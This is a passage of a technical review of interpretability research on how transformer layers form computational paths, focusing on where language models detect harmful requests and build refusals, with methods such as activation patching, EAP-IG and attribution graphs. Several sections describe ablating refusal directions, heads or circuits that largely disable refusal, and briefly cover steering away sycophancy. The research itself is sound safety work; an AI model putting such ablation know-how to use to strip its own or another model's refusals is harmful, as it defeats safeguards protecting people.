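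Qwen 3 32B was one exception to this pattern. Its early layers seemed to accumulate information without building on one another's results from earlier positions, until a layer around the 40th gathered much of it at once. Instruction tuning made little difference. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct showed the same split between its halves, though all layers mattered slightly more for future tokens.

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, offer an explanation close to the old idea of an ensemble. If many layers estimate the same correction and make different errors, the errors partly cancel. The squared error of an average of $n$ independent estimates is proportional to $1/n$, so the part of the loss that depends on depth should fall roughly as one over the number of layers. They fitted about 200 data points from an existing family of models and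 found that this part of the loss falls as $1/\text{depth}^{1.2 \pm 0.3}$.

Liu and colleagues also measured how far each layer rotates the residual stream. In Pythia-410m, the middle layers all rotated it by similar small angles for 99.6% of tokens. The first and last layers rotated it by nearly a right angle, so they probably do something different. Successive updates were only weakly correlated, which counts against the rival account that layers follow one smooth trajectory. Liu and colleagues accept that no single account fits everything, and that averaging may dominate while some layers build on others.

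*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) provides the closest counterpart to the image-network gradients. It reports that later layers have Jacobians closer to the identity matrix, so a small change in the stream passes through them almost unaltered. Paths that enter many late layers must then carry little gradient. The paper also measures usefulness by how much performance falls when a linear map replaces a layer. This score drops from 0.75 in a 12-layer model to 0.53 in a 32-layer model, which has 18 effective layers and 14 that contribute little. But a linear map can still transform its input, so a layer that scores as ineffective can be a necessary step on a path.

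### Reading a prediction before the last layer

Much of the evidence about late layers comes from the logit lens, a technique the blogger nostalgebraist published in 2020. It applies the final normalisation and unembedding directly to the residual stream at some layer, skipping the remaining layers. Csordás and colleagues found that these early read-outs begin to resemble the final prediction at about the depth where layers stop affecting future tokens. This supports their view that the second half of the network mostly refines a prediction.

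The logit lens can mislead. Belrose and colleagues found that in GPT-Neo-2.7B it systematically favoured some tokens over others, by around 4 to 5 bits for most layers. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction was often the input token. Their alternative, the tuned lens, fits a linear map and an offset for each layer to match the model's final output as closely as possible. It is less biased, but the fitted map can extract a prediction that the model's own unembedding could not yet read from the residual stream.

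Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, chose the logit lens for this reason. They gave models short family stories ending in a sentence such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", where the next word should name a relationship. In every model, relationship words became readable about two-thirds of the way through the layers. In almost all models, the total probability of these words then dipped in the final layers. In Phi-4-Reasoning, an extreme case, read-outs on the longest stories were up to 50% correct at intermediate layers but only 10% correct at the end, where the top token was often a blank line to fill in. Curth and colleagues suspect this happened because they did not use the model's chat format.

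Early read-outs can mislead because they favor common words. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied the tuned lens to four models. In Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time after the first layer, compared with about a third of the time after the final layer. Later layers changed nearly 80% of those early predictions. Since "I" is a common word, its appearance at the last marker in an early layer may reflect word frequency rather than refusal.

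Even a perfect lens would measure position in the layer stack, so we could not use it to distinguish a short path that ends in a late layer from a long path.

### Whether harder problems use more layers

If models solve problems in steps, harder problems should draw on later layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score,

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

where $e_l$ is the effect of skipping layer $l$ on later computation at future positions. The score rises if late layers matter more. They took 20 problems at each level from MATH, a set of graded maths problems, and from MQuAKE, whose questions need a known number of factual steps. The score did not rise with either difficulty or number of steps.

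They also trained linear maps to predict the activations of Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48 layers, from those of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so layer 14 of the small model corresponds roughly to layer 24 of the large one. The larger model appears to spread similar work over more layers. However, this experiment compared only one pair of models, and the extra layers could still perform new steps even when the linear match is good.

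Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the work to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5B to 32B parameters. They defined effective depth as the layer where a model switches from composing features to refining its prediction. Effective depth stayed a roughly constant share of all layers across model sizes. It did not increase in models trained to write long chains of reasoning, or when the task changed from everyday language questions to competition maths.

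The location of that switch depends heavily on the measure. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on GSM8K, it is layer 46 of 64 when defined as the point where layers start reinforcing the stream, but layer 58 or 60 by two logit-lens criteria. For the 1.5B reasoning model, one of the lens criteria gives layer 1 on GSM8K and layers 20 and 24 on the other two tasks. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable, so a constant ratio on these measures is weak evidence that every task uses the same depth.

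Curth and colleagues got a different result with the family stories. They varied the number of relationships a model had to combine from 2 to 10, and looked only at the single answer token. In the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, correct answers became readable several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Smaller models showed little difference. Using patching, they also found that information from the relationship words generally began to spread to other positions earlier when the story was longer. Curth and colleagues attribute the earlier null results to loose definitions of difficulty and to averaging over many tokens.

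Training could also change how a model uses its depth. When Curth and colleagues fine-tuned all of a model's weights on the stories, harder answers appeared in later layers, but when they fine-tuned only small additions to the attention weights, the answers stayed at about the same depth for every story length. The fully fine-tuned models lost their general language ability, so they don't represent ordinary safety training, but they show that fine-tuning can move a computation to earlier or later layers.

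Differences between tokens are larger still. Gupta and colleagues recorded the earliest layer at which the tuned lens ranked the eventual output token first. This was around layer 5 for determiners such as "the" and closer to layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. In three-token answers to factual questions, Pythia-6.9B settled on the first token around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. The first token commits the model to an answer, which makes the rest easier to predict. Refusals are similar, since an opening "I" or "I cannot" largely settles what comes next. Measuring depth over a whole refusal could therefore badly underestimate the depth used to produce its first token.

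### Why independent late layers do not imply short paths

Paths can be long even when late layers depend little on each other. In a 32-layer model whose second-half layers do not depend on one another at all, a path can still pass through all 32 blocks of the first half and then both blocks of one late layer. This independence shortens the longest path from 64 blocks to 34, but it does not constrain the first half, where Csordás and colleagues found that layers affect one another most.

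Running layers in parallel directly tests whether a layer depends on the output of the one before it. In *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025) gave neighbouring layers of Llama 2 7B the same input and added both outputs to the residual stream. Both layers still contribute, but the second can't use the first's output. If each whole layer counts as one step, an ordinary pair has four paths: through neither layer, through either one alone, or through both. Running the pair in parallel removes the path through both.

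Running layers 4 to 29 in parallel pairs reduced the model from 32 sequential steps to 19. With 13 pairs, only $(3/4)^{13}$, or 2.4%, of the layer-level paths remain. Perplexity, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the actual next token, rose from 6.2 to 9.1, an increase that Calvo González and colleagues describe as minor. The typical probability of the correct token fell from about 16% to 11%, so the missing paths made some contribution to the predictions. Removing layers outright did more damage than running them in parallel, which is expected if many late layers matter mostly for what they add by themselves.

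Running layers 17 to 27 all in parallel raised perplexity to 9.3. This is good evidence that many middle and late layers can work in parallel. But each layer in that range still received a residual stream built by 16 earlier layers, so the result is little evidence that any of them could work from the embedding alone.

Changes that matter for refusal can also be too small to stand out on a chart of dependence between layers. Suppose a late layer's addition has a size of 10, and the part of it along the refusal direction has a size of 1. If skipping an earlier layer removes exactly that part, the addition changes by only 10%. The two layers would look nearly independent on the chart, even though the late layer no longer contributes anything to refusal. When Csordás and colleagues removed one layer's addition from another's input, they found strong links between particular pairs of layers,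 some far apart, and a two-step refusal would need only one such link.

### Models that learn their own routes

Some newer models learn during training which routes to use. In a design called Block Attention Residuals, each attention or MLP sublayer uses a weighted average of earlier states instead of a fixed running sum, with weights that depend on the input. These weights explicitly measure how much each sublayer draws on the embedding, the current state, or summaries of earlier groups of layers.

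Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, tested whether these numbers indicate which routes matter. The model had 28 layers and 0.6 billion parameters, and its task was to look up a key's value in a short list. Javadov blocked one kind of source at a time, rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one, and measured the drop in the log-probability of the correct answer.

| Source blocked | Sublayers | Average weight | Fall in log-probability |
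|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | MLP | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Current state | MLP | 0.603 | 1.25 |
| Older groups of layers | Attention | 0.368 | 1.89 |
| Most recent finished group | Attention | 0.099 | 0.02 |

In the MLPs, the embedding had less than half the weight of the current state, but blocking it did five times as much damage. Nearly all of that damage came from MLPs in the first third of the model. The older groups mattered through attention in the last third, so late layers sometimes used information from much earlier in the stack.

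This is direct evidence of long skips in a trained model, but not of short paths. A summary of an older group includes the output of several layers, so a late layer that reads it can still be at the end of a long chain. The model also chose correctly among four options only 54% of the time. As a control, Javadov loaded an ordinary transformer into the same software, which assigned it routing weights from a fixed formula. Those weights looked like measurements but contained no information about what the model had learned. Finding the routes that matter requires an intervention, even when the routes are visible.

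### What an average over ordinary text can miss

Most of these measurements average over text that doesn't call for a refusal. Gupta and colleagues found that the ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of Wikipedia, and models predict these tokens earliest, so an average will inevitably reflect them.

Suppose one token in 10,000 begins a refusal, and deleting some layer lowers that token's probability from 99% to 0.7%. The loss on that token rises by about 5, so the average loss rises by 0.0005, which would raise a perplexity of 6.2 to 6.203. The layer would appear to hardly matter on a chart of average performance, even though the model has practically stopped refusing without it.

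Removing layers can harm some skills more than others. Csordás and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing half of a model's layers had little effect on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but clearly damaged maths performance. In their own experiments, they recorded the largest effect of skipping each layer instead of the average, because a late layer might matter only rarely. However, their prompts were maths problems, so even the largest effect doesn't reflect a layer's role in behaviours that none of the prompts triggered.

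## How to measure the paths behind one behaviour

Averages over ordinary text can hide refusal, so researchers who want to trace its paths have to measure refusal itself. They usually track the refusal log-odds at the last marker and compare the model's run on a harmful request with its run on a harmless one. They commonly use five methods, which differ in how much of a path they identify.

### Direct attribution: the last step of a path

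Direct attribution applies the final normalisation and unembedding to only the vector that one block added to the residual stream. This gives the amount by which the block raised or lowered the logit of "I", or of any other token. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) keeps the normalisation's divisor at its value from the ordinary run, which makes this step linear, and the result is then the block's direct effect. Ablating the block and letting every later block recompute its output gives the total effect, which also includes the indirect effect that travels through those later blocks.

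Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, adapt the idea to refusal. They choose a set $\mathcal{R}$ of refusal tokens and a set $\mathcal{C}$ of compliance tokens, read logits $z(h)$ from the stream $h$ at any depth, and compute

$$\mathrm{RES}(h) = \log \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} e^{z_r(h)} - \log \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} e^{z_c(h)}$$

A block's contribution is this score just after the block minus the score just before it. The contributions add up exactly to the change in the score from the embedding to the final stream.

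The method misses everything that happened before the block wrote its output. A last-layer head gets the same score whether its path has length one or 63, and a block that works entirely through later blocks scores zero. The token a path favours most can also be irrelevant to the outcome. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a one-layer model that correctly ends "ACETYLCHOLINE" with "E". The direct path gave its highest score to "Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION". "E" had the highest total score because all three paths scored it fairly high.

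### Activation patching: effects over all lengths at once

In patching, a researcher records an activation on one prompt, inserts it into a run on another, and measures the change in the output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two directions. Noising puts an activation from a harmless prompt into a run on a harmful one, which tests whether refusal needs the activation that was replaced. Denoising puts an activation from the harmful prompt into the harmless run, which tests whether that activation is enough to cause refusal.

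Noising and denoising can give different results. Suppose head A responds to the word "bomb", head B responds to a request for instructions, and a later block promotes refusal if either is active. Noising one head doesn't stop the refusal, because the other is still active, but denoising either one produces a refusal. If the later block promotes refusal only when both heads are active, noising either one stops the refusal, but denoising only one doesn't produce it.

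Patching measures a total effect, which combines every path from the patched component to the output. It also doesn't show the steps before that component. An activation from layer 30 of a run on a harmful prompt already contains the results of the 29 layers below it, so inserting it can produce a refusal even if none of those layers processes harmful input in the patched run. Ordinary patching also can't distinguish head A acting through head B from head A acting directly while B adjusts the strength of the signal.

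### Path patching: one named route

Path patching changes what one component receives from another and leaves the component's other inputs alone. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extend this to any set of complete paths. The researcher names the paths thought to matter, gives every other path the input from a different prompt, and measures how much the output changes. The proportion explained is one minus the ratio of this change to the change when every path gets the other prompt's input.

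Induction heads are among the best understood mechanisms, but in a test of the standard account of them in a two-layer attention-only model, the minimal set of paths explained only 28.2% of the heads' effect on the loss. Refining the set, mainly by adding paths in which a first-layer head reads its own position, raised this to 48.6%.

Path patching is the most direct test of path length, but a researcher has to name the paths first, and a 64-block model has far too many to try. The method also doesn't always isolate a single path. The original version, from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), freezes the other attention heads but recomputes the MLPs. A "direct" path from a head in layer 2 to a head in layer 32 can therefore pass through 30 MLPs, which makes its length 32 instead of two.

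Weng and colleagues use a coarser cut on refusal. They patch early attention blocks, then repeat the run with some later MLPs restored to their unpatched outputs. If $S_{\text{clean}}$, $S_P$ and $S_{P+D}$ are the final refusal scores without the patch, with it, and with both changes, then

$$S_P - S_{\text{clean}} = (S_P - S_{P+D}) + (S_{P+D} - S_{\text{clean}})$$

The first bracket is the part of the effect that restoring the MLPs blocks, and the second is the part that remains. A large blocked share doesn't identify a particular path. In one comparison on Gemma4-12B, restoring the chosen MLPs blocked 87% of the effect, but restoring a random set of later MLPs blocked 84%.

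### EAP-IG: a score for every connection

Even GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, or edges, between its components, and patching them one at a time is slow. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, it multiplies the change in $u$'s output between the two prompts by the gradient of a loss $L$ at $v$'s input:

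$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \nabla_v L$$

Gradient-based edge scores fail where the gradient is flat. Suppose a neuron's output rises from 0 to 1 as the evidence of harm rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. A harmful request supplies evidence of 3 and a harmless one supplies 0. The neuron's output differs by 1 between the two prompts, but its slope at 3 is zero, so the edge into the neuron gets a score of zero.

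*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) fixes this by averaging the gradient over several inputs on a straight line between the two prompts' embeddings, a method called EAP-IG (IG for integrated gradients). With five evenly spaced midpoints, the neuron receives evidence of 0.3, 0.9, 1.5, 2.1 and 2.7. Its slope is 1 at the first two and 0 at the rest, an average of 0.4, so the estimate is $3 \times 0.4 = 1.2$, close to the true difference of 1. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG found circuits at least as faithful as those from the plain gradient, though circuits built from actual patching were sometimes more faithful.

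EAP-IG takes a pair of prompts and a target score and returns a ranked list of edges. The score for an edge from $u$ to $v$ mixes paths of many lengths, because $u$'s output depends on every route into $u$, and the gradient at $v$ includes every route from $v$ to the output. The method also scores edges separately, so the ranking doesn't show which ones work only in combination.

### Two scores for a circuit

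Once researchers have chosen a set of edges $C$, they test it as a whole. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu use two scores. Let $m_1$ be the measured behaviour, such as the refusal log-odds, in a clean run on a harmful prompt, and $m_0$ the same measure in a corrupted run, for instance on a harmless prompt. In a $C$-only run, which gives $m_C$, the circuit's edges carry their clean values and all others carry corrupted ones. A $C$-ablated run, which gives $m_{\setminus C}$, does the opposite. The scores are

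$$F(C) = \frac{m_C - m_0}{m_1 - m_0}$$

$$N(C) = \frac{m_1 - m_{\setminus C}}{m_1 - m_0}$$

$F$ measures whether the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, and $N$ measures whether the behaviour needs the circuit. Following Hanna and colleagues, a circuit counts as faithful if $F$ is at least 85%.

In the earlier example with heads A and B, the refusal log-odds are 5 on the harmful prompt and −3 on the harmless one. The circuit $C$ contains only the edges into and out of head A.

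| How the later block combines the heads | $C$-only | $C$-ablated | $F$ | $N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 5 for A and 3 for B | 2 | 0 | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Adds 8 if either is active | 5 | 5 | 100% | 0% |
| Adds 8 only if both are active | −3 | −3 | 0% | 100% |

In the first row, for example, $F$ is $(2 + 3)/8$ and $N$ is $(5 - 0)/8$. The edges and path lengths are the same in all three rows, so neither score measures length. A circuit with a high $F$ and a low $N$ has a working substitute elsewhere in the model, which matters for the question of parallel routes.

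### Why a small circuit can contain long paths

Circuits with the same number of edges can have paths of very different lengths. With 20 edges, a circuit can connect ten blocks separately to the embedding and the output, so that each path passes through one block, or connect 19 blocks in a single chain, so that the only path passes through all 19. A circuit with every possible connection among ten blocks, the embedding and the output has 66 edges and 1,024 paths, which pass through anywhere from zero to ten blocks. The 699-edge refusal circuit that Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu report is compact, but it could consist of short paths, long ones or both.

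Some circuits contain no complete path from source to target. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) points out that taking the highest-scoring edges can produce disconnected pieces. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu therefore distinguish top-ranked sets from source-connected circuits, which keep only edges that lie on a complete path. To get path lengths from a connected circuit, one would have to group its paths by the blocks they enter and then test how much each group contributes.

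Steering changes behaviour by adding a vector to the residual stream, and a transmission circuit is the set of later edges that carries this change to the output. Because the circuit starts at the layer where the researcher adds the vector, it omits the computation that normally produces that signal. A large steering vector could also push a neuron past a threshold that ordinary requests don't reach, opening a route the model doesn't normally use.

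Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu found such a gap for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Steering through a graph of 2,998 edges lowered a sycophancy score from 80.2 to 39.4, nearly matching the 38.7 reached with the whole model. In runs where an instruction had made the model sycophantic, replacing only the component along the steering direction removed 30% of the shift in the model's preferences, while replacing everything except that component removed 49%. Much of the natural behaviour therefore depended on information that the steering vector didn't supply.

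### Attribution graphs: chains of features on one prompt

An attribution graph divides the computation on one prompt into smaller steps. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025) train a substitute for the model's MLPs. The substitute is made of features, which are units that are active on few inputs and often correspond to a recognisable concept. On the chosen prompt, they add back the substitute's errors so that its outputs match the original exactly, and they freeze the attention patterns and normalisation divisors. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. The resulting graph might link "bomb" to a feature for weapons, then to a feature for dangerous requests, and finally to the logit of "I".

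This method produces the most readable chains of the five, but the number of links in a chain is not the path length as defined here. One edge sums every route between two features through attention and skip connections, so it can cross many attention blocks. Each feature can also write to all later layers at once, so a single link can replace a chain of several MLPs. Chains end early at error terms, which have no inputs in the graph. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses 20% of the explained behaviour.

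Freezing attention also leaves out the paths that determine where each head attends, so the graph shows what a head copied from "bomb" but not why it attended to that word.

### How to bin refusal by path length

Unlike these methods, Veit and colleagues' sampling experiment gives a total for each path length. It could apply to refusal with a few changes, described below, but a search of preprints found no published measurement of this kind for refusal.

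Let $r$ be the refusal log-odds at the last marker, and let $x$ and $x'$ be the embeddings of a harmful and a harmless prompt with the same number of tokens. We can estimate how much paths of length $k$ contribute to refusal by sampling them in the backward pass as before, but starting from $r$. We take the dot product of the gradient that reaches the embedding with $x - x'$, average it over many samples, and multiply the average by $\binom{n}{k}$, the number of paths of that length.

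Veit and colleagues measured the size of the gradient, which is always positive. The dot product keeps its sign, so paths that oppose refusal count against it. It also makes the totals meaningful. If one repeats the measurement at many points between $x'$ and $x$ and averages, as EAP-IG does, the totals $C_k$ satisfy

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n} C_k = r(x) - r(x')$$

We can check the method on the two-block network from earlier, which turns 0.8 into 1.4. With a baseline input of zero, the method assigns 0.8, 0.533 and 0.067 to paths of length 0, 1 and 2, which add up to 1.4. It splits the second block's 0.2 between a short path and a long one, although neither could produce it alone. A large total for short paths therefore wouldn't prove that they could cause a refusal by themselves.

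Random sampling could also fail badly. A 64-block model has about 150 billion paths of length ten. If refusal depends on a handful of them, 1,000 samples will almost certainly miss them all. A better way is to multiply the gradient through every block by a number $s$, leaving the skip connections alone. Each path of length $k$ then picks up a factor of $s^k$, and one backward pass covers all the paths:

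$$D(s) = D_0 + sD_1 + s^2D_2 + \dots + s^nD_n$$

where $D_k$ is the total for length $k$ at one input. In principle, $n+1$ values of $s$ are enough to separate the lengths, though rounding errors would make this delicate for 64 blocks. The average length needs only the slope at $s = 1$, divided by $D(1)$. For the linear network with gains of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, this gives 0.59, which matches the average from its table of path contributions. (When large positive and negative totals cancel, the average can be misleading, and the separate totals are safer.) Repeating the measurement with frozen attention patterns would show how much of the total depends on changes in where the heads attend.

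The profile would need to be compared with another from the same model, such as one for the answer to an arithmetic question, or one for the same request before safety training. *Wider or Deeper* (2016) repeated the original experiment on four image networks. In three of them, long paths carried much smaller gradients than short ones, but in the fourth the gradients were closer in size. The range of 5 to 17 blocks that Veit and colleagues found is therefore no guide to the range in a language model.

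### Compensation after ablation

Ablating a block can do less damage than removing only its direct effect, even though later blocks also lose an input. McGrath and colleagues found this for most prompts and layers in a 7-billion-parameter model answering factual questions. When they ablated one attention layer, a later one often increased its contribution to the answer, which they call the Hydra effect. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation at about 70% of the lost contribution. At that rate, ablation would make a block that directly adds 2 to the refusal log-odds seem to add only 0.6.

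Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the later block was already counteracting the first block before the ablation, so it need not be reacting to damage. Suppose the first block adds 2 to the output directly, and a later neuron subtracts 1.4 in response to that addition. The short positive path and the longer negative path partly cancel, leaving a net contribution of 0.6. Ablating the block removes both effects, so the output falls by 0.6 without any later component switching on to compensate.

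To test this, they had four chat models judge statements true or false, and varied the signal in one or two key neurons in steps, from its normal value through neutral to its value on a prompt with the opposite answer. Of the 81 downstream units they examined, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of these opposed it. The response of a backup that switches on after damage should instead stay flat and then jump.

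Direct opposition may not explain every case. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) compared removing a group of heads entirely with cutting only their direct input to selected later heads. The backup heads raised their contribution after the full removal but not after the direct cut, so their response probably depends on intermediate blocks. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that a few neurons could supply most of a layer's repair while many others made small changes that mostly cancelled out. None of these experiments measured refusal. If refusal behaves similarly, single ablations will understate the importance of some short paths. Comparing each block's direct and total effects would help to identify those paths.

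### Unnatural activations, narrow contrasts and broken replies

Setting an activation to zero can put the model in a state that never occurs in ordinary use, and Hanna and colleagues repeat a warning that this may break the model even when the component is unimportant. Ahmad and colleagues add that replacing an activation with zero or an average removes different amounts of signal on different prompts, so the same ablation can vary in strength. Patching in values from a real prompt is safer, but a bomb request with one head's output taken from a cake request is still an unusual combination.

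The choice of prompts also determines which steps a method can find. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of replacing Angela Merkel with Joe Biden in a sentence about which country each leads. Patching then finds components that distinguish the two people, but not those that recognise a political leader. For refusal, comparing a request for instructions to build a bomb with one for instructions to bake a cake hides any component that responds equally to both. If refusal needs that component, the measured path will be missing a step and look too short. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu found their main refusal circuits by comparing runs on the same harmful prompt with and without the refusal direction, so these circuits don't show everything that distinguishes a harmful request from a harmless one.

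Finally, a damaged model can look compliant. If it gave equal probability to 100,000 tokens, ten of which open a refusal, its refusal log-odds would be about −9.2, even though it could no longer answer anything. So ablating a circuit could give a high $N$ by breaking the model. Removing random edge sets of the same size is a useful control, and it left the log-odds close to normal in Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu's refusal experiment. But they scored coherence only for sycophancy, and a specific set of edges can be essential to fluent text without mattering much for refusal. A stronger test would also check that the model still answers harmless requests well after the circuit is ablated.

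## From detecting harm to writing a refusal, stage by stage

Most current accounts of refusal start from the 2024 paper *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, which found that one direction in the residual stream controlled refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. The experimenters computed the harmful-minus-harmless difference at every layer and at every template token after the request, then kept the candidate direction that worked best. Removing that direction at all layers and positions largely disabled refusal. Adding it at one layer made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga can be dangerous.

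Removing a direction everywhere blocks every path that writes along it, so this half of the result provides little evidence about path length. Adding it at one layer is more informative, because it shows that later layers can turn the signal into a refusal even though earlier layers detected no harm. The experiment doesn't show how a harmful request produces the signal.

Early patching experiments on Llama-2-7B-Chat used prompts that all asked how to make something, such as a bomb or a pie. Copying activations from harmful runs into harmless ones had a surprisingly strong effect at a template token just after the request, and most of that effect came from attention heads in layers 5 to 10. Copying the outputs of six heads into a request about pie produced a partial refusal, in which the model offered to help but warned that it couldn't give a recipe with illegal ingredients. When the six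 outputs were doubled, the model refused outright. Both responses still mentioned pie, so the heads seem to have carried a harm signal separate from the topic.

### Where harm becomes detectable

In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed the signal across layers and tokens. They paired a prompt about making a bomb with one about making a cake. They then copied the residual stream at one token position, over three neighbouring layers, from the bomb run into the cake run and checked whether the model refused. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, copying at the word "bomb" caused refusal from the earliest layers on, as expected, because it swaps the word itself. The question mark after it is the same token in both prompts, so any harm signal there must have arrived through attention. Copying there had almost no effect in early layers and a very strong effect in the middle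 ones.

Across 40 pairs of prompts, the layers where copying an activation mattered were deeper for positions further past the harmful word. The effect weakened with distance and only partly recovered at the last token. A relay from token to token would produce this diagonal pattern, because each step needs another attention block. Separate heads that each attend directly to "bomb" would also produce it, if the heads acting at later positions happen to be in later layers. The map can't distinguish these two explanations, because a copied activation contains everything the lower layers put there.

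Probes also detect harm in earlier layers than they detect the decision to refuse. In *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), probes on Qwen3-4B could distinguish harmful from harmless requests across layers and tokens. With the model's reasoning switched off, they could distinguish refusals from answers only in later layers, mainly at the end of the user's turn and in the empty space where the reasoning would have gone. With reasoning switched on, refusals and answers overlapped throughout the reasoning text.

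*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* draws the same distinction using two directions. According to *Minionese* (2026), the method takes the harm direction from the instruction and the refusal direction from the template tokens that follow it. *HARC* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the two directions are most similar around layer 12 and least similar in layers 20 to 28.

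Information that a probe can read at one layer may not yet affect the model's reply. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, removed 250 harm-linked features from Gemma-2-9B-IT at three layers. A judge model scored how far each reply complied with a harmful request, from 0 to 5. Removing the features at layer 9 raised the score by only 0.05, compared with 0.85 at layer 20 and 0.75 at layer 31.

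Removing the features at layer 31 also changed replies that would have begun "I cannot provide" into impersonal warnings that the request was dangerous. By that depth, the features seem to affect how the model phrases a refusal as well as whether it refuses. The samples were small, with 10 to 20 prompts per condition. The near-zero effect at layer 9 doesn't rule out early detection, because later layers could recompute the harm signal from the request's tokens.

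### Where the refusal takes shape

The refusal direction is usually strongest near the model's middle layers, and refusal tokens become readable from there upwards. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that the direction peaks at layer 11 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 16 in Qwen3-8B. Refusal tokens then build up over layers 11 to 25 in Llama and 16 to 35 in Qwen.

Two other studies seem to disagree about which layers matter most. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) looks for the smallest set of consecutive layers in which pruning weights impairs refusal as much as pruning the whole model does. In all three models tested, a few layers roughly between the middle third and the upper half of the stack were enough. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) instead traces refusal signals to late MLP blocks and attributes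 context processing to the early layers.

Both results can be right. Pruning identifies a stretch of blocks that refusal requires, which could be where the harm signal becomes a refusal signal. The late MLPs may then convert that signal into particular words. Neither result gives a path length, since the required middle stretch could contain one essential block or a dozen that work in sequence.

### Whether the late stage depends on the early one

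Finding one stage in an earlier layer than another doesn't prove that the first feeds the second. Suppose a head in layer 8 responds to "bomb" and writes a harm signal that no later block uses, while a head in layer 28 reads "bomb" directly from the embedding and promotes "I cannot". A probe would find harm at layer 8 and the logit lens would find a refusal at layer 28, but these would be two parallel paths of length one. Distinguishing this case from a chain requires an experiment that changes the early component and measures the late one.

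Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, ran such experiments on six chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They started from 51 pairs of nearly identical prompts, one harmful and one neutral, such as a request to make a bomb and a request to make a model from everyday items. For each attention head they computed a detection score,

$$D = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\big(A_{\text{harm}}(t) - A_{\text{neutral}}(t)\big)\right]$$

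where $T$ is the set of positions at which the two prompts differ, and $A(t)$ is how much attention the last prompt token pays to position $t$. The heads with the highest scores, mostly in early and middle layers, are the detection heads. They attend to "bomb" much more than they attend to "model" in the same place.

Chu and colleagues chose the other two groups by what they write during the reply. At each layer $l$, they averaged the stream over the tokens of the reply to the harmful prompt, usually a refusal, subtracted the same average for the helpful reply to its neutral twin, and called the result the refusal direction $d_l$. A component's score is

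$$c = \mathbb{E}\big[\langle o, d_l \rangle\big]$$

where $o$ is the vector it adds to the stream, averaged over the reply to the harmful prompt. High-scoring attention heads are refusal heads, and high-scoring MLP neurons are safety neurons. Safety neurons can only transform a signal that attention has already delivered to their position.

The score averages over the whole reply, so a refusal head could matter mostly for the easy tokens after "I cannot" and little for the decision to refuse. Which heads count as refusal heads also depends on the method. Yan and colleagues use the term for heads in Qwen3-4B that attend to the empty reasoning space when the request is harmful, and the most influential of these are in the lower layers. Removing them also weakened the refusal signal. The two groups of heads probably have different functions.

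Chu and colleagues then set the top detection heads to zero, up to 5% of all heads, and measured how strongly the untouched refusal heads still wrote along the refusal direction. Their contribution dropped quickly, while removing the same number of random heads hardly changed it. Removing safety neurons, up to 3% of all neurons, lowered it even more.

They then patched the detection heads' output between the two prompts of each pair. The forward test put the neutral values into the harmful run, and the backward test did the reverse. The table gives the share of the gap in refusal-head output between the harmful and neutral runs that each swap accounted for.

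| Model | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 | 30.3% | 65.5% |
| Mistral | 34.6% | 70.6% |
| Guanaco | 31.1% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 31.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3 | 19.5% | 59.8% |
| LLaMA-3 | 0.7% | 18.2% |

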